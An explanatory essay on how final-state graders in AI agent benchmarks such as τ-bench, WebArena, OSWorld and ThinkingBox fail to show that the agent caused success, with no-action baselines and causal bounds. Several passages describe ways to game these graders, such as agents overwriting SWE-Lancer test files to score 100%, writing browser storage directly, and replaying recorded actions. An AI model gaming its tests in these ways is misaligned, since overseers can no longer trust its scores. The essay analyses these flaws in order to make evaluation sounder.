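# Causal attribution of task success in AI agent evaluations: does the goal state suffice?

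## What does a final-state check measure?

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by acting on software, such as looking up a record, editing a file or changing a booking. Developers often score an agent by checking the final state after it attempts a task. The agent passes if the file has the right contents or the booking has the right entry. This is a sensible test of whether the file or booking is correct. Whether it also tests the agent depends on how the file or booking came to be correct, which the final state doesn't show because it looks the same whoever made the change.

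### The parts of a test

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines most of the terms used here. The agent is the AI system under test. It acts in an environment, such as a shop's order database, by calling tools, which are small programs that read or change the database. A tool call that changes something is a write action. Many tests also include a simulated user, a second language model that plays the customer and answers the agent's questions.

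The harness is the software that sets up the environment, runs the agent, records the run and calls the grader. (Engineers also use "agent harness" to mean the code that lets a language model take actions. That code is part of the agent under test.) The trajectory is the ordered record of every message, tool call and event in the run. The grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, scores the finished run.

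A final-state check is a particular kind of grader. Write the trajectory as

$$h = (s_0, e_1, s_1, e_2, s_2, \ldots, e_T, s_T),$$

where each $s$ is a state of the environment and each $e$ is an event that leads from one state to the next. Someone or something is behind each event: the agent, the user, a member of staff, a timer. A grader in general can use the whole of $h$. A final-state check uses only the last entry:

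$$F(s_T) = 1 \text{ if the goal condition holds in } s_T, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Any two runs that end in the same state therefore get the same score. $F$ does not take the initial state $s_0$ or the events of the run as input, so for a given final state, the score is the same whether or not the environment changed and no matter who caused the change. The harness usually has this information because it recorded the trajectory, but the check does not use it. A designer can get around this limit if the state records its own history. For example, if a booking record has a "last edited by" field, the goal condition can specify who made the last edit.

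### Why designers adopted it

Earlier tests of web agents often compared the text of an agent's actions with a reference sequence, so an agent that took another valid route was marked wrong. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) instead grades what it calls functional correctness, which is whether the result achieves the goal. Its 812 tasks run on working copies of a web shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. One task is to post a question on the forum about whether one needs a car in New York. The grading program finds the latest post and checks that its URL contains the name of the New York forum and that its text contains "a car in NYC". It does not check who wrote the post.

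*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) repeats the complaint about single reference solutions a year later. It sets agents 369 tasks on real desktop operating systems. For each task, a "getter" function extracts the relevant part of the final state and an evaluator function judges it. In one task, the getter fetches the browser's cookies and the evaluator checks whether Amazon's are gone. The benchmark needed 134 different evaluator functions, which gives some idea of the labour involved.

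Checking a database record also has the advantage that nobody needs to make a judgement. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) tested customer-service agents, whose conversations vary widely from run to run even when the request is the same. Their annotators worded each task so that only one final database fits both the customer's wishes and the company's policy. The grader then tests whether the agent's final database is identical to that one. Yao and colleagues describe this as accepting slow annotation in exchange for fast evaluation. To find ambiguous wordings, they ran each retail task more than 40 times and rechecked the tasks that agents rarely or never passed.

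The check also catches agents that report work they have not done. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying that the flight is booked, but the database may or may not contain a reservation. A grader that reads only the closing message can pass the agent even when no reservation exists.

The method is still common. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across phones, computers and smart-home devices, checks device states and files after each task and describes its method as part of a "programmatic end-state evaluation paradigm". In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) call the method final-state evaluation and define it much as above, with a correct sequence of tool calls determining the target state. They concede in a footnote that a yes-or-no test of the end state doesn't measure efficiency or the quality of the interaction.

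The pure function $F$ simplifies the three older benchmarks. WebArena's formal reward takes the actions and intermediate states as arguments, and some of its tasks ask for an answer in words. OSWorld can give partial credit, and it includes 30 impossible tasks that the agent passes by declaring failure. τ-bench's reward is the product of two binary terms, one for the database and one for whether the agent's messages contain the required information, such as the amount of a refund. In practice, people often drop the extra terms. Keren and colleagues use only the final state for τ-bench, partly to match how others report results, and report that most of its tasks leave the additional checks on actions and communication out of the main reward. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) summarises WebArena's rule as checking the final state, the answer, or both.

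### Six ways to get a quiet room

Consider a hotel guest who wants a room away from the elevators and ice machines. The example comes from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, which describes a test system for business agents. A support agent assures the guest that it has added the request, while the booking's field for special requests is still empty, and the guest finds out at check-in. Microsoft's test for this task starts with the empty field and requires the note to be there at the end. It also requires a solved support ticket and a warning to the guest that the room is subject to availability. Leave those two out, so that the note is the whole goal, and add a hotel clerk who can edit the same booking. (Microsoft controls the starting record and every route by which it can change, so no such clerk can interfere in the real test.) The run can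 then end with the note in place in at least six ways:

1. The agent writes the note.
2. The note was already there when the run began, and the agent changes nothing.
3. A clerk writes the note unprompted while the agent is still looking up the booking.
4. A clerk writes the note because the agent asked for it.
5. The agent writes the note, but a clerk who goes through the day's bookings would have written it otherwise.
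6. The agent makes a faulty tool call, which raises an alert. A clerk investigates, sees what the guest wanted and adds the note.

All six pass. The last state is the same in each, and $F$ has nothing else to go on.

*MC-EvoBench* (2026), which tests agents in the game Minecraft on chains of tasks, has an evaluator that inspects the world before it requests any action from the agent. If the goal already holds, the stage passes with zero steps, so the rules explicitly allow case 2. This may be reasonable if the world carries over from one stage to the next, because the agent may have met the later goal earlier on, and it would be odd to make it repeat the work. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach for single tasks, requiring designers to verify automatically that the starting state does not already satisfy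 the goal.

In some tests, several participants can change the same database. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026), a participant may propose a change only through a tool that it owns, and the software records these events. The evaluator still compares only the final database with the correct one, though for seven tasks it also checks some natural-language statements. The study uses separate measurements on the event record to find where a run went wrong, because success "is a single bit".

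### Four claims behind one pass

A reader who sees "pass" next to an agent's name may conclude that the goal holds, that the agent caused it to hold, that the agent did so intentionally, or that the agent has the ability the task is meant to test. People easily confuse these claims because all four tend to be true in the ordinary case, where the agent simply writes the note.

A final-state check is designed to support the claim that the goal holds, which is true in all six cases. The guest who arrives at the hotel needs nothing more. But the check supports that claim only as well as the goal condition captures the task. Searching for the words "a car in NYC", for example, only approximates checking for a sensible question about cars. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that faults in WebArena's string matching inflated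 agents' scores by 5.2%. Checks can also score agents too low. Anthropic reports that during a test on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the grader failed its model Opus 4.5 for using a loophole in an airline's policy to reach a better result for the customer than the expected one.

The agent plainly did not cause the result if the note was there from the start or if the clerk wrote it unprompted. The other cases are harder to judge. One natural test counts the agent as a but-for cause if the note would have been missing without it. By that test, the agent that wrote the note itself did not cause the result, because a diligent clerk would otherwise have written it, but the agent whose blunder set off an alert did. Most people who read the two trajectories would want to credit the first agent and not the second. Adding "and the agent caused it" to the pass condition is therefore not enough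 without a definition of "caused".

The claim about intention is narrower. The word "intention" fits AI systems uneasily, but on a thin reading it requires that the agent was working towards the note and that the note came about in roughly the way the agent was working towards it. An agent that asks the clerk can meet this requirement, since asking the right person is a normal way to get something done on purpose. The agent with the faulty call does not meet it, because although it was trying to add the note and its action led to the note, this happened through the alert and the clerk's curiosity, which were not part of what the agent was doing.

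Developers and buyers usually want to know about an agent's ability, because it bears on the next thousand bookings. An experiment by D'Oro and colleagues shows that a program can cause success on most of a benchmark's tasks with little ability. For each task, they recorded the actions of a successful run by a frontier model. They then wrote a script of about one megabyte that repeats those clicks and keystrokes without looking at the screen. On OSWorld, the script scored 71.1% and the model 70.6%. On MobileWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, the script scored 41.5% and the model 32.7%. These benchmarks restore the same starting state every time, so the same actions give the same result. If the model succeeds in one of several attempts at a task, the script can repeat that attempt and pass every time. On DigiWorld, their own benchmark, which varies the data, the visual theme and the opening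 screen, the script scored only 6.9%, while the model scored 45.7%.

The script's own clicks produced the final states that it passed on, so it would also pass a causal test every time. But it cannot read a screen and decide what to do, and the static benchmarks could not detect this. An agent can also be capable without having caused the final state. If a clerk makes the booking first, the agent may have nothing left to do, and its pass is no evidence for or against its ability.

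An agent's success rate also depends on the simulated customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The average success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They note that the stronger customer models may have seen the tasks in training, so contamination could explain part of the spread.

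Zhu and colleagues say a benchmark has outcome validity if a positive result truly indicates task success, and task validity if the target capability is both necessary and sufficient for solving the task. Outcome validity is close to the claim that the goal holds, although "task success" could also mean that the agent achieved it. Task validity is close to the claim about ability. Neither definition separately covers causation or intention. Their checklist does tell designers to clear out leftover data before each task, which helps rule out a note that was already there. Its three items for graders that compare states cover which end states should count as correct, whether the grader also inspects parts of the state that the task should leave alone, and whether the target is too complex for a trivial change to reach, but they don't cover who made the change.

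## When does the final state show that the agent caused it?

The quiet-room note could appear in six ways, partly because a clerk could also edit the booking and the note might have been there from the start. If a designer rules out both possibilities, the final state becomes much stronger evidence of what the agent did. The argument for this has only a few steps, and much of the practical advice on building agent tests helps ensure that one of them holds.

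### The closed-environment argument

The argument needs three assumptions:

- The goal is false at the start: $F(s_0) = 0$.
- The environment is closed. Its state changes only through the agent's write actions, so after any other event $s_t = s_{t-1}$.
- Each run begins from a fresh copy of $s_0$ that no other run can reach.

Imagine the same run without the agent's write actions. Nothing else can change the state, so it stays as it was from beginning to end:

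$$s_T = s_{T-1} = \ldots = s_0, \quad \text{and therefore} \quad F(s_T) = F(s_0) = 0.$$

Without the agent's write actions, the run fails. So if the actual run passes, the agent must have made at least one write action, and its write actions taken together are a but-for cause of the pass. Because every run starts from a fresh copy of $s_0$, the designer needs to check only once that the goal is false there.

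The words "taken together" are needed here. If a tool call times out and the agent repeats it, the agent may write the same note twice. Neither write was necessary, because the other would have been enough, but there would be no note if the agent had made neither.

If a goal has several parts, each part must be false at the start for the agent to be credited with all of them. The quiet-room task, for example, requires a note on the booking and a solved support ticket. If the note were already there and the ticket were open, the goal as a whole would be false at the start, and an agent could pass by solving the ticket even though it hadn't added the note.

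Closure also has to be a rule of the environment, because the log of a single run can't establish it. The log may show that only the agent edited the booking, but it can't show whether a clerk would have made the same edit an hour later. In a closed environment, the clerk has no access to the booking and so couldn't have made the edit.

If the tools also respond the same way every time, the write actions are sufficient as well as necessary. This is why the replayed script of D'Oro and colleagues could pass most of OSWorld.

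### ThinkingBox's four conditions

ThinkingBox, the test system behind the quiet-room task, uses nearly the same idea. Microsoft gives each task a known initial state and expected outcome, a controlled set of tools, a responsive user, and a clean environment for every attempt. Microsoft claims that these conditions together make it possible to attribute the final state to one agent run.

The clean environment is a fresh copy with a known initial state. This comes close to assuming that the goal is false at the start, but a designer can know the initial state and still choose one in which the goal already holds. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), the research paper on the system, describes a check for this. Reviewers examined all 507 tasks individually, and one requirement was that the grader reject an agent that does nothing.

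Inferring from the final state that the agent caused it requires that only the agent can change the records. Li and colleagues supply this condition when they state that only the agent directly calls tools that change the state. Microsoft states instead that the agent can change records only through the tools provided for the task. That leaves open whether someone else could change them, and the inference doesn't need it, because an agent that changed the database through a back door would still have caused the change.

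The argument doesn't depend on the user being responsive, which only lets the test show whether the agent asks for the booking reference before acting. But the user must not be able to edit the booking, and Microsoft's four conditions don't require this. In a comparison with other benchmarks, Microsoft credits τ²-bench with all four, although *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the simulated phone customer 15 write tools. The four conditions may therefore tie a final state in τ²-bench to one run without establishing whether the agent or the customer made the change.

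A program called the Session Proxy keeps runs separate. The agent's tools run on servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. At the start of a run, the harness sends the proxy a session ID, the initial records and a list of permitted tools. The proxy starts a new process for each server and loads the records. The travel tasks need only one process, because one server holds all their booking, support, customer and payment tools. During the run, the proxy forwards each tool call to the right process for that session. At the end, the harness uses the same session ID to collect the effects for grading, and the proxy then stops the session's processes, even if the run failed. Twenty attempts at the quiet-room task can therefore run at once, each on its own copy of the booking.

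The agent never sees the tools that load, collect and shut down. Hugging Face's *ThinkingBox*, the documentation for an adapter to the system, says the other things kept private include session identifiers, credentials and grading code. This seems wise, since an agent with another run's identifier might be able to edit that run's records. The adapter also depends on a search server and several language models that it does not start. An outage in one of these can make a capable agent fail, so the adapter reports infrastructure failures separately. The closed-environment argument covers only passes, and a run may fail for reasons unrelated to the agent.

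### Does a user who can only talk break the argument?

The simulated user in ThinkingBox has no tools and cannot see the database or the grader's checks. It can affect the booking only by saying something that changes what the agent does next. Suppose the agent asks for the booking reference, the user gives it, and the agent writes the note. If the agent had not written the note, it would be missing whatever the user said, so its presence in the final state shows that the agent caused it.

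The user's reply is also a but-for cause, because the agent could not have found the booking without the reference. If a very helpful user even named the field to fill in and the words to put there, the agent would still have caused the note, but the user would have done most of the thinking. Li and colleagues try to prevent this by instructing the simulated user to answer only what the agent asks, copy names and numbers exactly from the facts supplied, and decline to do the agent's work.

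A language model may not follow such instructions, so they audited 19,390 of the user's replies. Two other models acted as judges and labelled 1,227 replies (6.33%) as ungrounded, meaning that the reply contradicted the available evidence or made an unsupported claim that mattered to the task. The true rate is probably lower, because two human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of 60 such labels, while agreeing with all 60 in a sample of replies that the judges had accepted. More troubling, the rate was 0.39% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B and 23.88% in conversations with GPT-5.2. Agents may therefore not face equally reliable users, and an invented detail could send an agent to the wrong record or perhaps help it. This makes agents harder to compare, but closure still holds because the user can't write to the database.

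The price of this design is that it excludes tasks in which the customer has to do something, such as restarting a phone.

### What breaks the assumptions, and which checks catch it

A designer can find goals that are already true by running the grader on the initial state. *LongCLI-Bench* (2026), a set of long programming tasks, accepts a task only if the tests for the required work fail on the initial code and pass on a human-written solution. Tests of existing behaviour must pass on both. An item in the checklist by Zhu and colleagues asks for an oracle solver, a program that automatically solves every task. An oracle solver shows that the tasks are possible, but it would also pass a task whose goal was true from the start, so the designer still needs to grade the initial state.

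Barres and colleagues apply a stricter test to their phone-support tasks, which they build from small faults. Each fault comes with a function that creates it, such as switching on airplane mode, a function that repairs it, and a condition that must hold afterwards, such as a working connection. Their software combines these into 2,285 tasks, from which they choose 114. For each task, it checks that the repairs together solve the problem and that the problem remains until every repair is made. This excludes tasks whose goal is already met at the start, and it should also exclude a task with two faults where fixing one restores the connection. If the software only checks the state after each repair in turn, it could still miss an unnecessary early repair. To show that every repair is needed, it would have to test the task with each one left out separately.

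A grader can also compare the state before and after a run. *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on copies of 11 well-known websites and grades actions by the difference between the initial and final states. A booking that was there from the start is not part of the difference, so it earns no credit. But if that booking already meets the goal, an agent that rightly leaves it alone fails, so the designer still has to correct the starting state.

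Records from an earlier run can make the goal true even when the designer checked the original starting state. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of writing the quiet-room note in any one attempt, and 20 attempts run one after another on the same booking with no reset. Once an attempt succeeds, the note stays and every later attempt passes. Attempt $j$ passes with probability $1 - 0.95^j$, so the expected score is

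$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20}\left(1 - 0.95^{\,j}\right) \approx 0.39.$$

If a success is left in place and makes every later run pass, an agent that succeeds one time in twenty would score 39% on average over twenty runs. The checklist guards against this by requiring benchmarks to clear leftover data. Zhu and colleagues found that BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, did not meet this requirement because it neither protected its database file from changes nor restored it between runs.

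A database cleared of leftovers may still need to contain some records. *ClawForge* (2026) generates command-line tasks, some of which require the agent to repair or replace outdated records. Every run of such a task has to start with the same outdated records.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026), which tests agents on text-based terminal programs, adds another safeguard. For some tasks, its software computes a short code from the project and task names and puts it in the starting files, the instructions and the goal condition. A result left over from a different task fails because it has the wrong code. But a result left over from an earlier attempt at the same task would have the right code, so the environment still needs to be reset. A different code for each run would detect both kinds of leftover result.

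When two runs share an account, each run's changes are outside events for the other. One agent may pass because the other made the booking, or fail because the other cancelled it. Separate sessions prevent this. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li et al., 2026) runs seven agent benchmarks under a common harness and likewise confines each task's changes to its own runtime. If designers can't separate the accounts, comparing the whole database with the expected one helps. The checklist's item on irrelevant state is meant to catch an agent's own side effects, but it can also expose another run, for example through an extra support ticket. If the other run wrote exactly the expected note and nothing else, the comparison won't detect it.

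Background jobs can change the state while the agent is still reading. A hotel's software might copy room preferences from a guest's profile every night. To find such jobs, a designer can leave the environment alone for as long as a real run would last and then compare it with the initial state. The passage of time can also make a condition true without any write action, such as "the free cancellation period has ended". ThinkingBox fixes the evaluation time, and REAL locks dates and time zones. Some benchmarks, such as Gaia2, deliberately change the environment during a run, so the argument doesn't apply to them as it stands.

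Live websites break closure because their owners and other visitors can change them at any time, and a designer can't fix this from inside the test. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* includes the item "Setup does not change over time (e.g., no live website)". Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section, which lowered a leading open-source agent's measured performance there by 28 percentage points. A change could also help an agent, for example if a hotel's staff fixed the problem before the agent reached it. REAL avoids this by using fixed copies of websites, and UniACE can replace live web access with saved snapshots.

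The checklist's item on isolation requires that agents have no access to the correct answers, which is a separate matter from whether the agent caused the final state. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, agents could overwrite the test files and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. An agent that did this would certainly have caused its pass. In REAL, agents can control the browser at a low level and run their own code inside a page. The websites keep their state in the browser's storage, so an agent could in principle write a booking straight into storage without using the website. Microsoft's controlled tools are useful here because they restrict how the agent can reach the final state.

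Zhu and colleagues scored three benchmarks that rely on final states as follows in 2025:

| Checklist item | τ-bench | WebArena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears leftover data and state between runs | Met | Met | Met |
| Keeps the correct answers away from the agent | Met | Met | Met |
| Uses a setup that does not change over time | Met | Met | Not met |
| Has an oracle solver | Met | Not met | Not met |
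| Accepts every successful end state | Met | Met | Met |
| Checks irrelevant as well as relevant state | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Sets targets that trivial changes can't reach | Not met | Met | Met |

τ-bench does well on the environment, and its simulated user has no tools. Yet in some of its tasks the agent should refuse the request and change nothing, so the goal holds from the start, which is how an agent that gave only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks.

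### What the argument leaves open

Even in a perfectly closed environment, the argument only justifies crediting the run as a whole. It does not identify the write action that mattered or divide the credit between the language model and the code that connects the model to its tools. That code can greatly affect scores. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o scored 61.2% and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 20.0% in the original results. Under the common harness in UniACE, GPT-4o scored 28.7% and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 55.7%.

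The agent may also cause the right result by mistake. Suppose it tries to add the quiet-room note to a different guest's booking, but types the wrong reference and edits the correct booking instead. The note was missing at the start, only the agent could write it, and the copy was fresh, so the agent caused the note.

Causing a result once does not show that an agent can do so reliably. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3.8-27B passed 89.35% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 10.93% all 20 times. If ThinkingBox's environment is as closed as its design implies, the agent caused all of those passes, including the ones it could not repeat.

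## How often does an agent that does nothing pass?

In a closed environment where every goal is false at the start, an agent that does nothing scores zero. In τ-bench's airline tasks, some goals already hold at the start. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent giving only empty responses passed 38% of the tasks, or 19 out of 50. A GPT-4o agent that could look up and change bookings had passed only 35%.

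A benchmark's no-action baseline is the score a do-nothing agent gets on the same tasks under the same grader. It costs almost nothing to measure, because an empty trajectory contains no model output and so requires no model calls. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) probed τ-bench's official scorer this way on the retail tasks.

### Why doing nothing can be right

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel and refund a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, check the fare rules and refuse, leaving the database unchanged. Tasks like this also require no particular information in the agent's messages, so an agent that does nothing meets both parts of τ-bench's reward.

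The grader does detect wrong changes. When *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* corrupted the content of one database write in a passing trajectory, the score fell from 1 to 0. The same probe found that an empty trajectory passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks, or 4.3%. Zhu and colleagues report 6% for retail, or about seven tasks. The two groups may have used different copies of the tasks, but both figures are far below the airline baseline.

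Other trivial agents can do slightly better. Zhu and colleagues also tried one that prints the whole database, so that it also passes checks for required text. It scored 40% on airline tasks and 9.6% on retail. On WebArena, a do-nothing agent passes 4.4% of tasks, partly because some questions have no answer and the model that grades them accepts an empty reply. On OSWorld, an agent that declared every task impossible would pass about 8%. A designer should therefore try a few kinds of trivial agent. Under the checklist, developers should report such results, but WebArena's and OSWorld's developers do not.

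Doing nothing compares even better when the score measures consistency. The project repository of Yao and colleagues lists a later airline score of 42% for GPT-4o, just above the do-nothing agent's 38%. When an agent must pass a task on all four attempts, GPT-4o's score drops to 20%. The do-nothing agent passes the same 19 tasks every time, so its score stays at 38% for any number of attempts.

Many stronger models have scored below the baseline. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on the 50 airline tasks with the same surrounding code. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, but at least seven models scored under 38%, including GPT-5 at its medium setting (30%), o3 (20%) and DeepSeek R1 (10%, or five passes). If the answer key was the one Zhu and colleagues tested, DeepSeek R1 failed at least 14 of the 19 tasks it could have passed by doing nothing. In each of those, it must have changed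 something it should have left alone, unless some of the runs broke down and the harness counted them as failures.

### Did later versions fix this?

Sierra, the company behind Yao and colleagues' benchmark, has since released τ²-bench and τ³-bench. Its announcement of τ³-bench describes fixes to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. The fixes correct wrong expected actions, remove ambiguities and tighten the evaluation criteria, and many came from outside audits by Amazon and contributors at Anthropic. The announcement does not mention agents that do nothing.

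An agent that does nothing would still pass a sample airline task from τ³-bench, the successor to the original benchmark of Yao and colleagues. In the task, a customer wants to cancel a reservation more than 24 hours after booking it, and argues that somebody told her she didn't need insurance. The lists of expected actions and required information are both empty. The task file includes a statement that the agent should refuse, but the reward counts only the database and the required information. One task doesn't establish the baseline for all 50, but anyone with the code could measure it by grading an empty run of each.

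An agent that does nothing fails some tasks in other parts of the benchmark. *Tau3 Bench*, an unofficial guide to the code, describes telecom tasks in which the correct action is to transfer the customer to a human. The grader checks for the transfer itself.

Correcting errors in the tasks doesn't necessarily lower the baseline. *SABER* (2025) found contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks and released a corrected set, τ-bench Verified. A Princeton leaderboard page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, reports known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. According to its companion page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, these include answer keys that cancel flights the policy forbids cancelling. Correcting such a key may make changing nothing the right answer, which would raise the baseline. Princeton's cleaned version drops all 24 tasks instead. The remaining 26 could include any number of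 the 19 tasks that a do-nothing agent passes, so the baseline could be anywhere from 0% to 73%.

### What a score of 60% can hide

The do-nothing agent passes 19 of the original 50 airline tasks, and the other 31 require action. An agent that scores 60% passes 30 tasks. It might have passed all 19 no-change tasks and only 11 of the others. Or it might have failed every no-change task, by granting requests it should have refused, and passed 30 of the other 31.

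| | No-change tasks passed (of 19) | Action tasks passed (of 31) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 19 | 0 | 38% |
| Timid agent | 19 | 11 | 60% |
| Eager agent | 0 | 30 | 60% |

An airline would want to know which agent it was buying, because the timid one completes about a third of the work that customers are entitled to, while the eager one completes nearly all of it but also gives refunds that customers aren't owed.

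Subtracting the baseline from the score doesn't help, because both agents are 22 points above it. Let $a$ be the number of tasks that the agent passes and the do-nothing agent fails, and let $b$ be the number that the do-nothing agent passes and the agent fails. The difference between the two totals is

$$30 - 19 = a - b = 11.$$

The subtraction gives only $a - b$, the number of tasks the agent solved minus the number it spoiled. Here the difference is 11, so $b$ can be anything from 0 to 19 and $a$ anything from 11 to 30. A task-by-task comparison gives $a$ and $b$ separately. They are 11 and 0 for the timid agent, and 30 and 19 for the eager agent. For this comparison, the developer only has to publish, along with the average, which tasks the agent passed. If the agent attempts each task several times, the same comparison works with a pass rate for each task.

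### The probability of necessity

Statisticians faced this problem long before there were AI agents. Suppose 60% of patients recover with a drug and 38% recover without it, and we want to know how many of those who took the drug and recovered did so because of it. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013; the paper dates from 2000) shows what such figures can and cannot establish. It uses the probability of necessity, which is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the supposed cause, given that both did occur. For a benchmark, this is the share of the agent's passes that would have been failures if the agent had done nothing.

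Write $p_1$ for the agent's pass rate and $p_0$ for the no-action baseline. The bounds are

$$\frac{\max(0,\; p_1 - p_0)}{p_1} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{\min(p_1,\; 1 - p_0)}{p_1}.$$

With $p_1 = 0.60$ and $p_0 = 0.38$, the lower bound is $0.22/0.60 \approx 0.37$ and the upper bound is 1, which correspond to the 11 out of 30 and 30 out of 30 in the example.

The bounds require exogeneity (no confounding), which roughly means that the agent and the do-nothing agent must attempt equally difficult tasks. This holds automatically when both attempt all 50 tasks. It would fail if a developer compared the agent's score on a selected subset with the do-nothing agent's score on the full set.

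Getting a single value instead of a range also requires monotonicity, the assumption that the agent never fails a task it would have passed by doing nothing ($b = 0$). The probability of necessity then equals the lower bound, 0.37. Anyone who subtracts the baseline and treats the difference as the agent's own contribution is assuming monotonicity. DeepSeek R1's score of 10% suggests that this assumption is a poor one for τ-bench, where an agent can easily spoil a task by taking unnecessary actions.

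Tian and Pearl mention that courts have often assigned responsibility when exposure more than doubles the risk of harm, because under exogeneity the probability of necessity is then above one half. An agent that scores 60% against a baseline of 38% has a ratio of only about 1.6. It would have to score more than 76% before we could conclude from the averages alone that most of its passes depended on it. High scores do narrow the range, since an agent that passes 40 of the 50 tasks must have solved at least 21 of the 31 that require action.

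In medicine, the range is hard to remove because nobody can both give a patient the drug and withhold it. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) attempts to narrow the range using partial knowledge of how the causes are connected. A harness, however, can restore the starting state and run the same task again with no agent. If the environment is closed, the no-action result is the same every time, so the designer can count the passes that depended on the agent instead of estimating bounds.

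### The agent that rightly refuses

Comparing an agent with one that does nothing is unfair to a careful agent. Suppose one agent reads the fare rules, sees that the ticket is non-refundable and refuses to cancel it, while another never replies. Both leave the ticket unchanged. Neither caused the final state by the but-for test, since it would have held anyway, and a task-by-task comparison gives neither any credit, even though the first agent did what the airline wanted.

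Dropping these tasks would be a mistake, because the benchmark would then reward agents that grant every request. A designer could add a second baseline, an agent that always does what the customer asks. Compared with that baseline, the careful agent makes a difference, because it keeps a ticket that would otherwise be gone. But the silent agent keeps the ticket too, so the second baseline can't separate them either.

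One remedy is to require the agent to refuse and explain why. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a separate implementation of τ²-bench, uses a grading model to judge whether an airline run also meets goals stated in ordinary language, such as refusing a request, so an agent that says nothing fails. But an agent could refuse every request with the same polite excuse, and model graders make mistakes. Zhu and colleagues found that a grader in WebArena accepted an answer of 45 + 8 = 53 minutes when the correct answer was 63. The required explanation should therefore include a fact that the agent can learn only from the booking.

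A second remedy is to check the trajectory for a call that retrieves the booking. An agent that never looked up the booking could then no longer pass with a stock excuse. But the call doesn't show that the agent used what it read, so an agent that retrieves every booking and then refuses every request would still pass. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) makes the general point that an agent benchmark can confirm an outcome without showing whether it depended on the information the agent had acquired. A strict list of required calls could also fail an agent that found the fare rules by another valid route.

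A third remedy is to pair each impossible task with a similar one that is possible. In the second task, the customer makes the same request in the same words, but the ticket is refundable. The agent gets credit only if it refuses the first request and completes the second, so an agent that does nothing fails the second task and an agent that grants everything fails the first. The table shows how some simple agents would do on the non-refundable request under each rule, with the last column covering the pair.

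| Agent | Final state only | Explained refusal | Refusal and lookup | Pair, final states only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Always refuses with a plausible excuse | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Looks up the booking, then always refuses | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Grants every request | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Checks the fare rules and follows them | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

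Pairing looks like the best of the three, and it needs only final-state checks. If the 19 no-change tasks each had a twin and each pair counted as one item, the airline set would still have 50 items and the do-nothing agent would pass none. An agent could still pass some pairs by guessing. If it ignores the ticket and refuses with probability $p$, it passes a pair with probability $p(1-p)$, at most one in four. If it has to pass the same pair three times, the chance is at most one in 64.

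The two tasks in a pair must differ only in the fact that decides the case. In the τ³-bench sample task, the customer argues about insurance after the agent refuses. If only customers with non-refundable tickets argued, an agent could learn to refuse anyone who argues. Pairs also take more work to write, and an agent can fail a pair for the wrong reason. An agent that understands the fare rules but misuses the cancellation tool gets no credit for its correct refusal, so it is worth also reporting the result for each task separately.

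### How much evidence do benchmark scores carry?

The no-action baseline tests whether a correct final state would have been correct even if the agent had done nothing. Several audits in 2026 found that benchmark records often can't establish that the state was correct in the first place. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) sorts such audits by whether they examine the task files, the grader's verdicts or the agent's own claims.

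*Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?* re-examined completed runs from five benchmarks. For each run, it checked whether the stored records support the benchmark's claim of success, contradict it or leave it undecided. Counting the undecided runs first as failures and then as passes gives a lower and an upper bound on the score.

| Benchmark | Reported score | Range the records support | Undecided runs |
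|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 61.0% | 15.9–65.9% | 50.0% |
| AgentDojo | 80.7% | 63.7–80.3% | 16.7% |
| τ³-bench retail | 77.0% | 70.7–71.0% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| MiniWoB | 40.0% | 39.3% | 0.0% |

AndroidWorld's range is wide mainly because its records often lack the phone's state after the run. For τ³-bench retail, the records are enough to decide nearly every run, but they contradict the reported result in 24 cases, some of them because the grader accepted runs in which a required action had failed. AppWorld's score did not change. These ranges concern only whether the claimed outcome occurred, so a do-nothing agent's pass on a non-refundable ticket would presumably count as supported, because the database was in the required state.

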